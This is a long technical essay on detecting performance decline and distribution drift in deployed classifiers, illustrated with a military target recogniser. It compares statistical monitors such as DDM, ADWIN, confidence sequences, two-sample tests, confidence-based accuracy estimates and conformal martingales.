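Two later algorithms don't require the designer to specify error rates in advance. Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed one of them, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004) for models that learn continuously from a stream of labelled cases. After i cases, the monitor computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p) / i). It stores p and s from when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and an alert when p + s reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s. After an alert, the system trains a new model on the cases that arrived since the warning.

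DDM assumes that every case is labelled soon after the prediction, that errors are independent, and that there are at least 30 cases. It also assumes that a model in a stable environment keeps improving as it learns, so that any significant rise in the error rate is suspicious. A frozen recogniser doesn't improve, and a chance run of few errors early on can set the stored minimum too low. The documentation for Frouros, a drift detection library, shows one remedy, which is to run the recogniser on a warm-up set before checking for drift.

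A bigger problem in long service is that DDM detects a rise in errors more slowly as cases accumulate, because p averages over every case since the start. After 1,000 checked cases at an error rate of 5%, DDM needs about 250 more cases to detect a rise to 12%, if errors come at exactly their average rate. After 10,000 checked cases at 5%, it needs about 660. Gama and colleagues report that DDM never detected drift on census data from a single point in time, where none should exist, but one such test is weak evidence of how often DDM raises false alerts.

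ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the lifelong average. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keep a window of recent results whose length depends on the data. Each time a result arrives, the algorithm tries out ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two error rates differ by more than a limit, it drops the oldest results and tries again. In the basic version, the limit for parts of n₀ and n₁ cases is

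√( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n / δ) ),

where n is the length of the whole window and δ is the chance of a false alert that the user accepts at each step. The window grows while nothing changes, which makes the comparison more sensitive, and shrinks after a change.

ADWIN assumes that the results are independent and lie within a fixed range, which right-or-wrong results always do. It doesn't assume any particular size of change, so it needs more data to detect one. With δ = 0.002, the basic formula needs more than 3,000 checked cases on each side of the change to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 12%. A refined version needs fewer because it accounts for the low variance of the results when errors are rare. ADWIN also cuts its window when the recogniser improves, so an operator has to check the direction of the change before treating a cut as an alert.

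### Why a daily test goes wrong

A simpler plan would be to run an ordinary significance test every morning, but the chance of a false alert would grow with each test. At the usual 5% level, testing each day's new cases gives a 5% chance of a false alert per day and a 79% chance of at least one over 30 days. The chance grows more slowly if each test uses all the cases accumulated so far, because one day's data largely overlap with the next day's, but in theory a false alert is still certain eventually.

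Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed the effect of repeated checking with simulated zeros and ones whose true average never changed. They computed an ordinary lower bound for the average, set to be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong about that often when they computed it once. When they recomputed it as data came in, up to 1,000 values, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

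Splitting the permitted error among the days corrects for repeated testing. For example, the first day might get half of it, the second a quarter, and so on. If the overall allowance is 5%, the tenth day's share is only about 0.005%, and the test can hardly detect anything. A slower split helps, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it still gave a looser bound than a method built for continuous use.

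That method is the *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds, one after each case, in which the chance that any bound is ever wrong is at most δ. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each checked case that the recogniser has made an error. The odds make the bet fair if the error rate is 5%. For example, an error might multiply the gambler's money by 2.4 and a correct answer by 0.926, which averages out at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money in a fair game *ever* reaches 1/δ units is at most δ, however long the game lasts. With δ = 0.05, an observer can therefore reject an error rate of 5% if the money reaches 20 units. The risk of rejecting it wrongly is at most 5%, with no correction needed for watching every bet. Repeating the game for every possible error rate and discarding the rejected rates leaves a lower bound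 on the true rate.

The cumulative-sum test uses the same multipliers as this example, but takes their logarithms. In that test, Page's reset restores the gambler's money to one unit whenever it falls below one, so he will eventually reach any target. The test can therefore guarantee only a long average time to a false alert, whereas a confidence sequence can guarantee a small chance of ever giving one.

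### A tolerated loss and two bounds

Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences to build a monitor that ignores drift unless it does harm. The user first chooses a loss function, which can be any measure of error with a fixed range, such as 1 for a wrong identification and 0 for a right one. The average loss is the *risk*. The user also chooses a tolerance ε, the increase in risk that is still acceptable. The monitor then works with two bounds:

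1. Before deployment, it computes an upper bound U on the risk under the original conditions, from a set of labelled cases that played no part in training. The chance that the true risk lies above U is at most δ₁.
2. In service, it computes a lower bound L on the current risk and updates it with each new label. L comes from a confidence sequence, so the chance that it is ever above the true risk is at most δ₂.

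The monitor gives an alert as soon as L > U + ε. If the real increase in risk is within the tolerance, an alert can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever giving a false alert is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This guarantee holds for any kind of drift, even if labels arrive late or in batches. However, the labelled cases must be selected at random, because a confidence sequence computed only from reported targets bounds the risk among those targets rather than the risk across all cases.

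When conditions keep changing, L is a bound on the average risk since deployment, so the monitor responds slowly late in service. Suppose a recogniser made 50 errors on 1,000 acceptance images. U is then about 6.5% at a δ₁ of 2.5%, and a tolerance of three percentage points puts the alert line at 9.5%. If the recogniser's error rate is 5% for 1,000 checked cases and then rises to 12%, the average since deployment takes another 1,800 checked cases to reach 9.5%. Even with no statistical uncertainty, the monitor would need that many cases to raise an alert, ten times as many as the cumulative-sum test.

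Podkopaev and Ramdas describe avoiding this by starting another test at every new case and giving an alert when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ cases before a false alert, so δ must be 0.001 to match the 1,000 cases in the earlier example. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detector of this kind and finds that its delay varies inversely with the size of the harm, so it detects a badly failing recogniser quickly.

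### Stretching a few late labels

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to get more information from each label. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds unchecked images to the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. A second model labels the unchecked images, and the few true labels are used to correct the resulting error estimate. Suppose the recogniser and the second model disagree on 8% of unchecked images and 5% of checked images, and the recogniser is wrong on 7% of the checked images. The estimated error rate is then 8% + (7% − 5%) = 10%. Because the correction comes from true labels, the estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, although a poor model does little to reduce the number of true labels needed.

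Adding unchecked images sped up detection only modestly. In a test on photographs blurred by noise, with one true label and 15 unchecked images at each step, the average risk passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor alerted at about step 760, and the version using true labels alone at about step 800. Zhang and colleagues also accepted a 25% chance of ever giving a false alert, which is high for a monitor that might take a recogniser out of service.

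Late labels need not delay detection if the system has other evidence of decline. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses medical tissue images to test a system that combines evidence of drift with small audits. When labels arrived up to 100 steps late, detection took 21 steps instead of 20. Full recovery took 78 steps instead of 54, because the system couldn't confirm without labels that it was safe to resume normal operation.

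Deliberately checking some kinds of case more than others helps against an opponent who attacks one weak spot. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses most of its limited labels on cases similar to those where the model recently made large errors, and the rest on kinds of case that nobody has checked for a while. Control charts then track the largest errors and the spread of all errors, rather than the overall average. A new type of netting over one missile launcher might show up on such a chart long before it affected the average. The method still has to find its first error on a netted launcher by checking neglected kinds of case, so it could miss the weak spot if very few labels go to those checks.

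### False alerts, delay and labelling effort

For the rise from 5% to 12%, the table shows what each improvement requires under the cumulative-sum test, using a simple calculation: the threshold divided by the average gain.

| Guaranteed average before a false alert | Threshold | Delay in checked cases | Delay in identifications, 1 in 20 checked | Delay in identifications, 1 in 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
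| 1,000 checked cases | 6.91 | 183 | 3,700 | 18,300 |
| 10,000 checked cases | 9.21 | 244 | 4,900 | 24,400 |

Making false alerts ten times rarer adds only a third to the detection delay, because the alert threshold grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alerts. Checking a fifth as many cases makes the delay five times as long.

Checking identifications takes far more work when targets are rare and the question is how many the recogniser misses. To detect a rise in the share of missed targets from 5% to 12%, the monitor needs checked results for about 183 real targets. At a base rate of 5%, analysts must audit about 3,700 random objects to find that many. At 0.5%, they must audit about 36,600, and if they audit one object in twenty, the recogniser will have processed about 730,000 objects by the time of the alert. An armed force could park some of its own vehicles in the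 search area and count how many the recogniser finds. This takes much less effort, but it would not show how the recogniser handles an enemy's new paint or decoys.

Checking at a constant rate is wasteful, because a monitor could check rarely in normal times and check everything once results suggest a decline. Cao proves that a rule that chooses its checks only from earlier results needs, to a first approximation, at least ln(A)/h + 1/b identifications to detect a decline, where h is the average gain per checked case (0.0377 above) and b is the share checked in normal times. The second term is the wait for the next check after the decline begins. In the example, the sum is about 183 + 20 = 203 identifications, compared with 3,700 at a constant rate. The result is exact only for very long gaps between false alerts, and Cao leaves open whether any rule can reach the limit.

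Cao also tested a rule that starts intensive checking when the inputs change, though only the labels can trigger an alert. The models predicted income from American census records. In one set of runs, a change in the population raised the error rate. In the other, the inputs stayed the same and only the right answers changed, which is concept drift. The table gives mean delays, measured in cases, with runs cut off at 200,000 cases.

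| Share checked in normal times | Harmful input change: input trigger | Harmful input change: best label-only rule | Concept drift: label-only rule | Concept drift: input trigger | Concept drift: both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,063–2,030 | 3.4–3.6 times as long | 4,906 | 136,060 | 9,614 |
| 0.5% | 1,131–2,118 | 5.7–5.9 times as long | 8,417 | 171,413 | 17,597 |
| 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 12.2–12.9 times as long | 18,957 | 193,622 | 41,934 |

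The input trigger hardly slows down as labels become scarcer, provided that the inputs change. When they don't, it is nearly useless. With 0.2% of identifications labelled, it gave no alert in 458 of 500 runs. A rule that combines both triggers is about as fast as the input trigger when the inputs change, and takes roughly twice as long as the label-only rule when they don't. The combined rule would be the natural choice for a recogniser that may face both snow and good decoys.

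The input trigger can require so many labels that it would be hard to use in a war. When Cao moved the income model from California to Washington, D.C., its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, yet the trigger required more than 99.7% of the labels because the population looked different. If a recogniser moved from grassland to desert, the trigger could likewise require checks on almost every identification, even if accuracy had not fallen. The rule also depends on labels being available on request, which they seldom are for targets in enemy territory.

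## Detecting decline when no identifications can be checked

An armed force operating over enemy territory may never learn what most of the reported objects were. Its monitor can then use only the images and the recogniser's answers. Suppose a recogniser with a probability of detection of 0.9 normally flags 18% of the objects it examines, but one week it flags 34%. The table gives two possible explanations for the increase.

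| Situation | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 0.10 | 18% | 50% |
| More targets | 30% | 0.10 | 34% | 79% |
| More false alarms | 10% | 0.28 | 34% | 26% |

In the second row, the opponent has brought up more vehicles, and each report is more likely to be correct than before. In the third, the false-alarm rate has nearly tripled, and about three reports in four are wrong. The flagged share is the same in both rows, so an operator cannot tell from it which has happened.

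### Why the images alone are not enough

A monitor can also use the images themselves, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even unlimited images do not remove the problem. Suppose a tester knew the old data perfectly, labels included, and knew exactly how often each image turns up now. She could still work out an arbitrary classifier's current accuracy only by assuming enough about the shift to fix P(Y|X), the probability of each class given the image. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore depends on such an assumption, stated or not, and fails when the assumption is false.

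The same change in the images can mean that a recogniser has improved or got worse, depending on whether the cause is prior shift or covariate shift. In a simple example, half the vehicles in the old data are tanks and half are trucks, and a crude recogniser calls every bright image a tank and every dark one a truck. Since 90% of tanks and 30% of trucks look bright, it is wrong on 20% of all images. Later, the share of bright images rises from 60% to 84%, which either kind of shift could explain equally well. If this is prior shift, tanks now make up 90% of the vehicles and the error rate has fallen to 12%. If it is covariate shift, a bright image is as likely to show a tank as before, and the error rate has risen to 23%.

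Detecting that the images have changed is much easier than estimating accuracy. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that detecting such a change means testing whether the images are statistically independent of their arrival time. Some tests will detect any change in P(X), given enough data. Hinder and colleagues show that no such universal detector exists for changes in P(Y|X), even with labels, because a tester would have to compare the right answers for the same image at two different times, and exact repeats hardly ever occur. She can detect these changes if she can restrict the kinds of drift that may happen, for example to data that follow normal distributions. An operator with labels can tolerate this limit because she can measure the error rate directly and does not need to know which factor changed.

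Pure concept drift cannot be detected without labels. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on ranking company shares, proves that when only the right answers change, no combination of label-free scores detects the change better than chance. The perfect decoys in the first section are an example. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that label-free detectors of concept drift rely on P(X) and P(Y|X) often changing together. This is often a reasonable assumption for real decoys and new vehicle types, which rarely look exactly like the old objects, but an alert then shows only that the images have changed.

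### Comparing old and new images

A *two-sample test* measures how unlikely the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. Here the two sets are reference images from the original conditions and recent images. A radar cut-out of 128 by 128 pixels contains 16,384 numbers, too many to compare one at a time, so monitors commonly compare *learned features* instead, which are the few hundred numbers a network reduces an image to before it assigns a class.

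The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one feature at a time. For each value x, let F(x) be the share of recent images whose feature is at or below x, and let F_ref(x) be the same share for the reference images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

KS = max over x of |F(x) − F_ref(x)|.

If a radar's rising gain shifts a feature enough to open a gap of 0.2, about 95 images on each side are enough for an alert at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 features, the tester must divide the 5% among 500 tests, which raises the number to about 250 images on each side.

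Rare changes are much harder to detect this way. If new netting covers 2% of the vehicles and nothing else changes, the gap cannot exceed 0.02 in any feature, and even a single-feature test would need more than 9,000 images in each of the two sets. According to DataEval's documentation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more sensitive to shifts in the bulk of the data than to changes among extreme values. For rare events such as unusual weather, the documentation recommends the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extreme values more weight, but warns that this test may also react to noise that does not affect the recogniser.

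Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how the features vary together. Suppose two features are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the reference images they always have the same sign, and in the recent images they always have opposite signs. Each feature's distribution is unchanged, so both gaps are zero.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a similarity function, or kernel,

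k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for two images with identical features and falls towards 0 as the distance ‖x − y‖ grows. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly it falls. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = average k between two reference images + average k between two recent images − 2 × average k between a reference image and a recent one.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages agree and the result is zero. In the example with the signs and σ = 1, it is 0.51 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.135, or about 0.75. To find how large a value chance alone could produce, the monitor pools all the images, splits them at random many times and recomputes the discrepancy for each split. In principle, MMD with this kernel can detect any difference in the distribution of the features. However, the computing time grows with the square of the number of images, and a poor choice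 of σ can hide a real difference.

MMD would detect a fault that makes the noise in two radar channels correlated. It would miss a change that doesn't affect the features, and a network trained to distinguish ten vehicle types may well discard the details that distinguish an eleventh. Both tests also give false alerts, for instance when the terrain changes from grass to sand without reducing accuracy.

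More data make such false alerts more likely, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. One of the detectors in DataEval limits this by capping the sample size in its calculation. It uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and compares the average reconstruction error of recent images with that of the reference images. The calculation treats the recent images as numbering at most 75, however many arrive, so the average error has to rise by about a fifth of a standard deviation to trigger an alert. The cap therefore screens out small changes, even though some of these can be harmful.

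### Estimating the new mix of classes

A tester who is willing to assume prior shift can get much more out of the flagged share. If each class still looks as it did, the probability of detection D and the false-alarm rate F have not changed, and only the base rate B can explain a new flagged share R. Since R = D × B + F × (1 − B),

B = (R − F) / (D − F).

In the opening example, this gives a new base rate of (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.30. This rate can then be used to calculate precision and to apply the first section's Bayes correction to the confidence scores.

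In 2018, Lipton and others set out a version for any number of classes. It starts from the *confusion matrix*, a table made from labelled images that shows how often the recogniser gives each label to each true class. If 80% of howitzers and 15% of tanks get the label "howitzer", the number of "howitzer" reports must equal 80% of the howitzers plus 15% of the tanks, plus contributions from the other classes. Each label gives one equation, and solving them together gives the new share of every class. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) applies the same assumption to a stream of unlabelled cases to detect a change in the class mix as soon as possible.

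The method detects a fall in the share of real targets. In *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) do not count such a change in the class mix as drift, because it would not normally affect accuracy. That is reasonable when accuracy is what matters, but in the first section's base-rate example, precision fell sharply while accuracy rose.

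If the assumption is wrong, though, the estimate will also be wrong, and the error may go unnoticed. For the third row of the opening table, the method would still estimate a base rate of 30% and precision of 79%, although the true figures are 10% and 26%. An unseen class causes a similar error, because the calculation distributes the new objects among the known classes. Occasionally the error is detectable because the result is impossible. For instance, if the recogniser flagged only 5% of objects, the formula would give a base rate of −6%, which in a large sample could only mean that D or F had changed.

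The estimate is also noisy when the recogniser is weak. With a sample of 1,000 objects, the flagged share can be measured to within about 3 percentage points. Dividing by D − F = 0.8 increases that margin to roughly 4 points. If the recogniser hardly separates targets from clutter, D − F may be only 0.1, and dividing by it increases the margin to about 30 points.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

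Average confidence can be used to estimate a recogniser's accuracy without labels. The two are equal when the recogniser is perfectly calibrated on the new images, but calibration seldom carries over to images of a new kind. When Garg and colleagues used this method on satellite images, the estimates were off by 34 percentage points on average. Recalibrating the network on labelled images from the original conditions reduced the error only to 13 points.

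They propose a different use of the same scores, *average thresholded confidence*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Measure the recogniser's error rate on labelled images from the original conditions. Suppose it is wrong on 200 of 1,000.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the same number of those images, 200, have a confidence below it. Suppose that t is 0.72.
3. Take the share of new images with a confidence below t as the estimated error rate. If 350 of 1,000 new images fall below 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

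The method needs only the number of images below the threshold to keep matching the number of errors when conditions change. The 200 images below the threshold don't have to be the same 200 that the recogniser got wrong. On the satellite images, the two numbers nearly matched, and the estimates were off by about 3 points.

Garg and colleagues also prove when the method works for a simple classifier, which relies partly on a genuine feature of each class and partly on a misleading clue that usually accompanied the class in training. When the clue becomes less reliable, accuracy falls and the method estimates the new accuracy correctly. A radar recogniser that has learned to rely on the ground around a vehicle has the same kind of weakness. The result is therefore encouraging for a move to new terrain, although a deep network is far more complicated than their model.

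In the same model, the method overestimates accuracy if the strongest examples of the genuine feature disappear, as might happen when vehicles are partly concealed. New varieties of a familiar class also cause large errors in the estimate. Garg and colleagues tested networks that sort photographs of living things into 17 broad classes. The estimates were off by 4 points on average when the images changed but the varieties within each class did not, and by 11 when the varieties were new. A tank model that entered service after the network was trained would be a new variety.

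Garg and colleagues tested whether labels from an earlier change could be used to correct such errors in advance. They took a related method, which estimates the loss of accuracy from the fall in average confidence, then fitted a correction on familiar varieties and applied it to new ones. The correction reduced the average error from 24 points to 13, but thresholded confidence achieved 10 points without any correction. The relation between confidence and accuracy was different for the new varieties.

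### Confident errors

A neural classifier can be confidently wrong because of how it calculates confidence. It computes a raw score s for each class and converts the scores into numbers that add up to one:

confidence in class i = exp(sᵢ) / sum of exp(sⱼ) over all classes j.

Only the differences between the raw scores affect the confidence. Raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the first class, tank, a confidence of 97.6%, and so do scores of −4, −8 and −9, although each is 10 lower. The first image may resemble a tank, while the second may resemble nothing in the training data, with tank only the closest of several poor matches.

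A classifier's confidence can rise as its answer becomes wrong. Ackerman and colleagues describe a well-known example in which a classifier correctly identified a photo of a panda with about 60% confidence. After researchers added carefully chosen noise to the photo, the classifier labeled it a gibbon with over 99% confidence.

Every monitor that uses only these confidence numbers has this weakness. Average confidence would have suggested that the Air Force recogniser was right 90% of the time when it was right 25% of the time. Thresholded confidence also fails if the wrong answers score above the threshold. DataEval offers a monitor based on entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the class probabilities. For two classes, entropy is 0.69 when the recogniser is evenly split and 0.06 when it puts 99% on one of them. A confident error therefore has low entropy, just as a correct answer on an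 easy image does, and a recogniser that makes many confident errors may appear to have improved.

A recogniser's confidence scores are still useful when unfamiliar images lower them. Ackerman and colleagues compare the distribution of confidence in each new batch with a baseline. In one experiment, they left a class of photographs out of training and then mixed it into the later data. When the unseen class made up 4% of the data, the distribution hardly changed. From 7%, at least half of the simulated runs gave an alert, which they counted as detection. A handful of new missile launchers among hundreds of trucks would be well below that share. The researchers also found that the unseen class could either raise or lower confidence, so a monitor that checks only for a fall would miss some changes. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (2020),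 Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues track confidence continuously instead of in separate batches, with alert thresholds that allow for repeated testing.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to estimate the error rate is to train a second recogniser on the same images, with different random starting values, and measure how often the two disagree. They should usually agree where the training data determine the answer, but may guess differently on unfamiliar images. Garg and colleagues tested a method that uses this disagreement rate as the estimated error rate. On the satellite images, its estimates were off by about 6 percentage points on average, twice as much as those from thresholded confidence.

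Disagreement doesn't reveal errors that both models share. Suppose both models give the same wrong label to 15 of 100 images, and each model alone mislabels another 5. Each has an error rate of 20%, but they disagree on only 10 images. Shared errors are likely when both models have learned the same shortcut. For example, two networks that learned to associate sandstone with one vehicle type could agree on that type wherever sandstone appears. Disagreement would reveal a change to new terrain if its unfamiliar texture led the two networks to guess differently.

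Ginsberg and others developed a stronger version in 2023 as a test for harmful covariate shift. They train further models to match the original model's outputs on its training data but differ from them as much as possible on the new images. If these models can differ from the original much more on new images than on held-back images from the original conditions, the training data do not determine the right answers for the new images. The test works only if the right answer for a given image stays the same, so like the simpler method, it can't detect a perfect decoy.

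### Batches and single images

All these methods assess a batch of images. An *out-of-distribution score* instead measures how unusual one image is compared with the training data. DataEval provides several. The simplest is the average distance between the image's features and those of the most similar reference images. Another uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which also shows which part of the image is unusual. The system flags images that score above a threshold, which is often set so that a small fixed share of reference images would exceed it.

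Batch tests can overlook a few very unusual images. If 10 of 1,000 recent images show a vehicle type absent from the training data, they can shift the cumulative distribution of any feature by at most 0.01. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the 1,000 recent images with 1,000 reference images would raise an alert only if the distributions differed by about 0.06. Scoring each image separately, with a threshold that 1% of ordinary images exceed, might flag all 10, along with about 10 ordinary images.

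A slight fault that affects every image is easier to detect in a batch than in single images. If a lens drifts out of focus and raises every image's score by a fifth of a standard deviation, the share of images above the threshold rises only from 1% to about 1.7%, assuming normally distributed scores. But the average score over 1,000 images rises by more than six standard errors, which a batch test would easily detect.

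A targeting system may need both a check on each image and a test across many images, because they inform different decisions. An operator about to approve a strike needs to know whether this image resembles anything in the training data, and a result that arrives 1,000 images later is too late. A commander deciding whether to keep using the recogniser needs to know about a fault that degrades every image a little.

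Neither result measures error. The recogniser may correctly identify a tank in snow, even if it has never encountered snow, and it may misidentify a decoy that looks ordinary. A distance score also depends on the features used to compute it. If the network's features don't capture the turret shape that distinguishes a new vehicle, the image will score as close to familiar ones.

### Conformal test martingales

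A *conformal test martingale* adds up evidence from single images until it justifies an alert. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *WATCH* before extending it. The monitor first ranks each new image by strangeness among n reference images. With a version that uses inputs alone, the strangeness score could be the distance score above. The rank becomes a p-value:

p = (number of reference images stranger than the new one + u × number of ties) / (n + 1),

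where the image counts as a tie with itself and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If 99 of 999 reference images are stranger than the new one, p is about 0.1. As long as conditions stay the same, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Strictly, the images must be *exchangeable*, which means that the order in which they arrive carries no information.

The gambler from the previous section can bet against this even spread. In the version that Prinster and colleagues use, each bet multiplies his money by

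1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 if he bets on small p-values, 1 if he bets on large ones and 0 if he sits out. Their strategy spreads the money over the three options and moves it between them as results come in. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies his stake by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The multipliers average 1 if the p-values are evenly spread, so the game is fair and Ville's inequality applies as before. With an alert at 100 times the starting money, the chance of ever giving a false alert is at most 1%, and a run of 14 images with p-values of 0.1 would be enough if the whole stake were on small values.

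This makes the method well suited to a lasting change such as the arrival of snow, because nobody has to decide in advance how many images to collect. It is poorly suited to isolated oddities, such as a single vehicle of an unfamiliar type, because each image can multiply the money by at most 1.5, and reaching 100 therefore takes at least 12 images. A version that uses only images also cannot detect a change in the correct answers. A harmless move to new terrain breaks exchangeability too, so it triggers an alert just as a harmful one does.

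### Alerts for harmful change only

Prinster and colleagues address the last of these problems, using the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, the inputs change but the model does no worse, since young adults were common in its training data and are easier to predict. If it admits patients far older than any in the training data, the model may fail. A new microbe that is unusually severe in children would change the right answers while the inputs stayed the same.

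Their system, WATCH, runs two martingales side by side, the first on inputs alone and the second on inputs with their labels. Once the first detects a change, the second adapts by giving more weight to reference cases that have become more common. If images over sand are now twice as frequent, each reference image over sand counts double in the ranking. New cases then no longer rank as unusual under a mild covariate shift, so the second martingale gives no alert. If the new inputs are unlike anything in the reference set, reweighting cannot help and the second martingale gives an alert. If it gives an alert while the first has detected nothing, the likely cause is concept drift.

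The limit on false alerts now depends on the weights, which the system must estimate from the data. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected their theory, which at first left out a necessary assumption, though they say the correction does not affect their experimental results. The second martingale also needs a label for every new case it tests, which is a more basic obstacle for target recognition. Hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, but when no identifications can be checked, the system can run only the martingale that uses inputs alone, which does not separate harmful change from harmless change.

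*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the two-bound monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas to work without labels in service. It uses a second model, trained to predict from the image alone how wrong the recogniser is likely to be. Predicting the error can be easier than recognising the object. If the recogniser is weak only in woodland, for example, the second model just has to recognise woodland.

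The method then sets a threshold on the predicted error so that at most about a fifth of the flagged cases are false. Suppose the recogniser gets 100 of 1,000 labelled images wrong, and the second model flags 90 images, 72 correctly and 18 falsely. In service, the second model flags 200 of 1,000 images. If no more than 18 of those flags are false, the recogniser must have made at least 182 errors, so its error rate has risen from 10% to at least 18%. The full method adds margins for chance to these figures before comparing the two bounds.

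The condition "if no more than 18 of those are false" reflects the crucial assumption that the share of images the second model flags even though the recogniser was right, averaged since deployment, does not exceed its original level. Under this assumption, the chance of ever giving a false alert stays below a limit that the user chooses. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their data. Snow could cause a large one if the second model flagged every snowy image while the recogniser still identified most of them correctly.

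The guarantee limits false alerts but does not ensure that a decline will be detected. A decoy that looks like an easy tank to both models will never be flagged. Even with a perfectly stable second model, this version of the test is slow, because it compares the errors that the second model finds with all the errors in the original data. In the example, no amount of data could trigger an alert until the flagged share rose from 9% to almost 12%. Amoukou and colleagues therefore prefer a more sensitive version that compares flagged errors in the new data with flagged errors in the original data, which were 72 per 1,000. Its guarantee covers a rise in that narrower figure, so the test could give an alert if the second model recognised more of the errors, even if the total stayed the same.

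The more sensitive version worked fairly well in their tests, even though the second models were poor at predicting the size of an error. Across thousands of artificial changes to four tables of data, it detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alerts were false. With census data from different American states and years, only 2% of its alerts were false, but it detected just 48% of the harmful changes. They counted any increase in error as harmful, so many of the missed changes may have been small.

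They also tried the method on photographs of faces, with a network that does badly on men with blond hair. When such men became more common, the monitor responded almost as it would have with true labels. But the second model had learned from labelled photographs in the same collection, which already included blond men. The equivalent for a recogniser would be a setting it is known to handle badly, such as woodland, becoming more common. A new type of vehicle or a new paint scheme would be missing from both models' training data, and the second model could fail on the same images as the recogniser. Only labels from service, such as the few that the monitor of Zhang and colleagues uses, could reveal such failures.

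## Trials of drift monitors on image data

Researchers test a drift monitor on a known change in the images. They can inject the change, for example by adding noise to half of the test images, or collect images from another place, sensor or season. They then run the monitor on changed and unchanged samples of images. The monitor's *power* is the share of changed samples that trigger an alert, and its false-alert rate is the share of unchanged samples that do. The detection delay is the number of images between the change and the alert.

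Measuring a monitor's false-alert rate takes many unchanged samples. If a monitor is tested on five and gives no alert, its true false-alert rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 unchanged samples without an alert.

A trial must also record whether accuracy fell. Suppose a trial includes ten changes, five of which reduce accuracy. A monitor that alerts on all ten has a power of 100%, and one that alerts only on the five harmful changes has a power of 50%, yet an operator would prefer the second. In most trials, however, an alert counts as false only if the images did not change.

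### An early comparison

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared monitors on two standard collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They added noise to images, rotated, moved and enlarged them, removed images of one class, and made *adversarial* images, which contain noise designed to fool the classifier. They applied most changes at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or all of the images. The monitors received between 10 and 10,000 images and tested for a change at the 5% significance level. The table gives the share of changed samples that the monitors detected, averaged over all the changes.

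| What the monitor compares | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Predicted labels only | chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
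| Output of a classifier trained to tell old images from new | binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall uses only the ten class probabilities that the classifier already produces. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests did about as well as MMD, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the correction for multiple tests makes the separate tests conservative. The classifier trained to tell old images from new did badly on small samples, partly because it uses half of the images for training.

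These averages count every missed change as a failure, which is too strict. The best method detected the strongest rotations and enlargements in 97% of samples of 1,000 images, but detected the weakest noise in only 10% of samples, even of 10,000 images. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they usually do, that noise typically alters a pixel by less than half a per cent of the scale, so missing it probably makes no difference to an operator.

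Changes were harder to detect when they affected a smaller share of the images. When a change affected every image, the best method detected it in 64% of samples of 100 images. When it affected one image in ten, the method detected it in 25% of samples of that size and 66% of samples of 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that checking images individually may work better in such cases.

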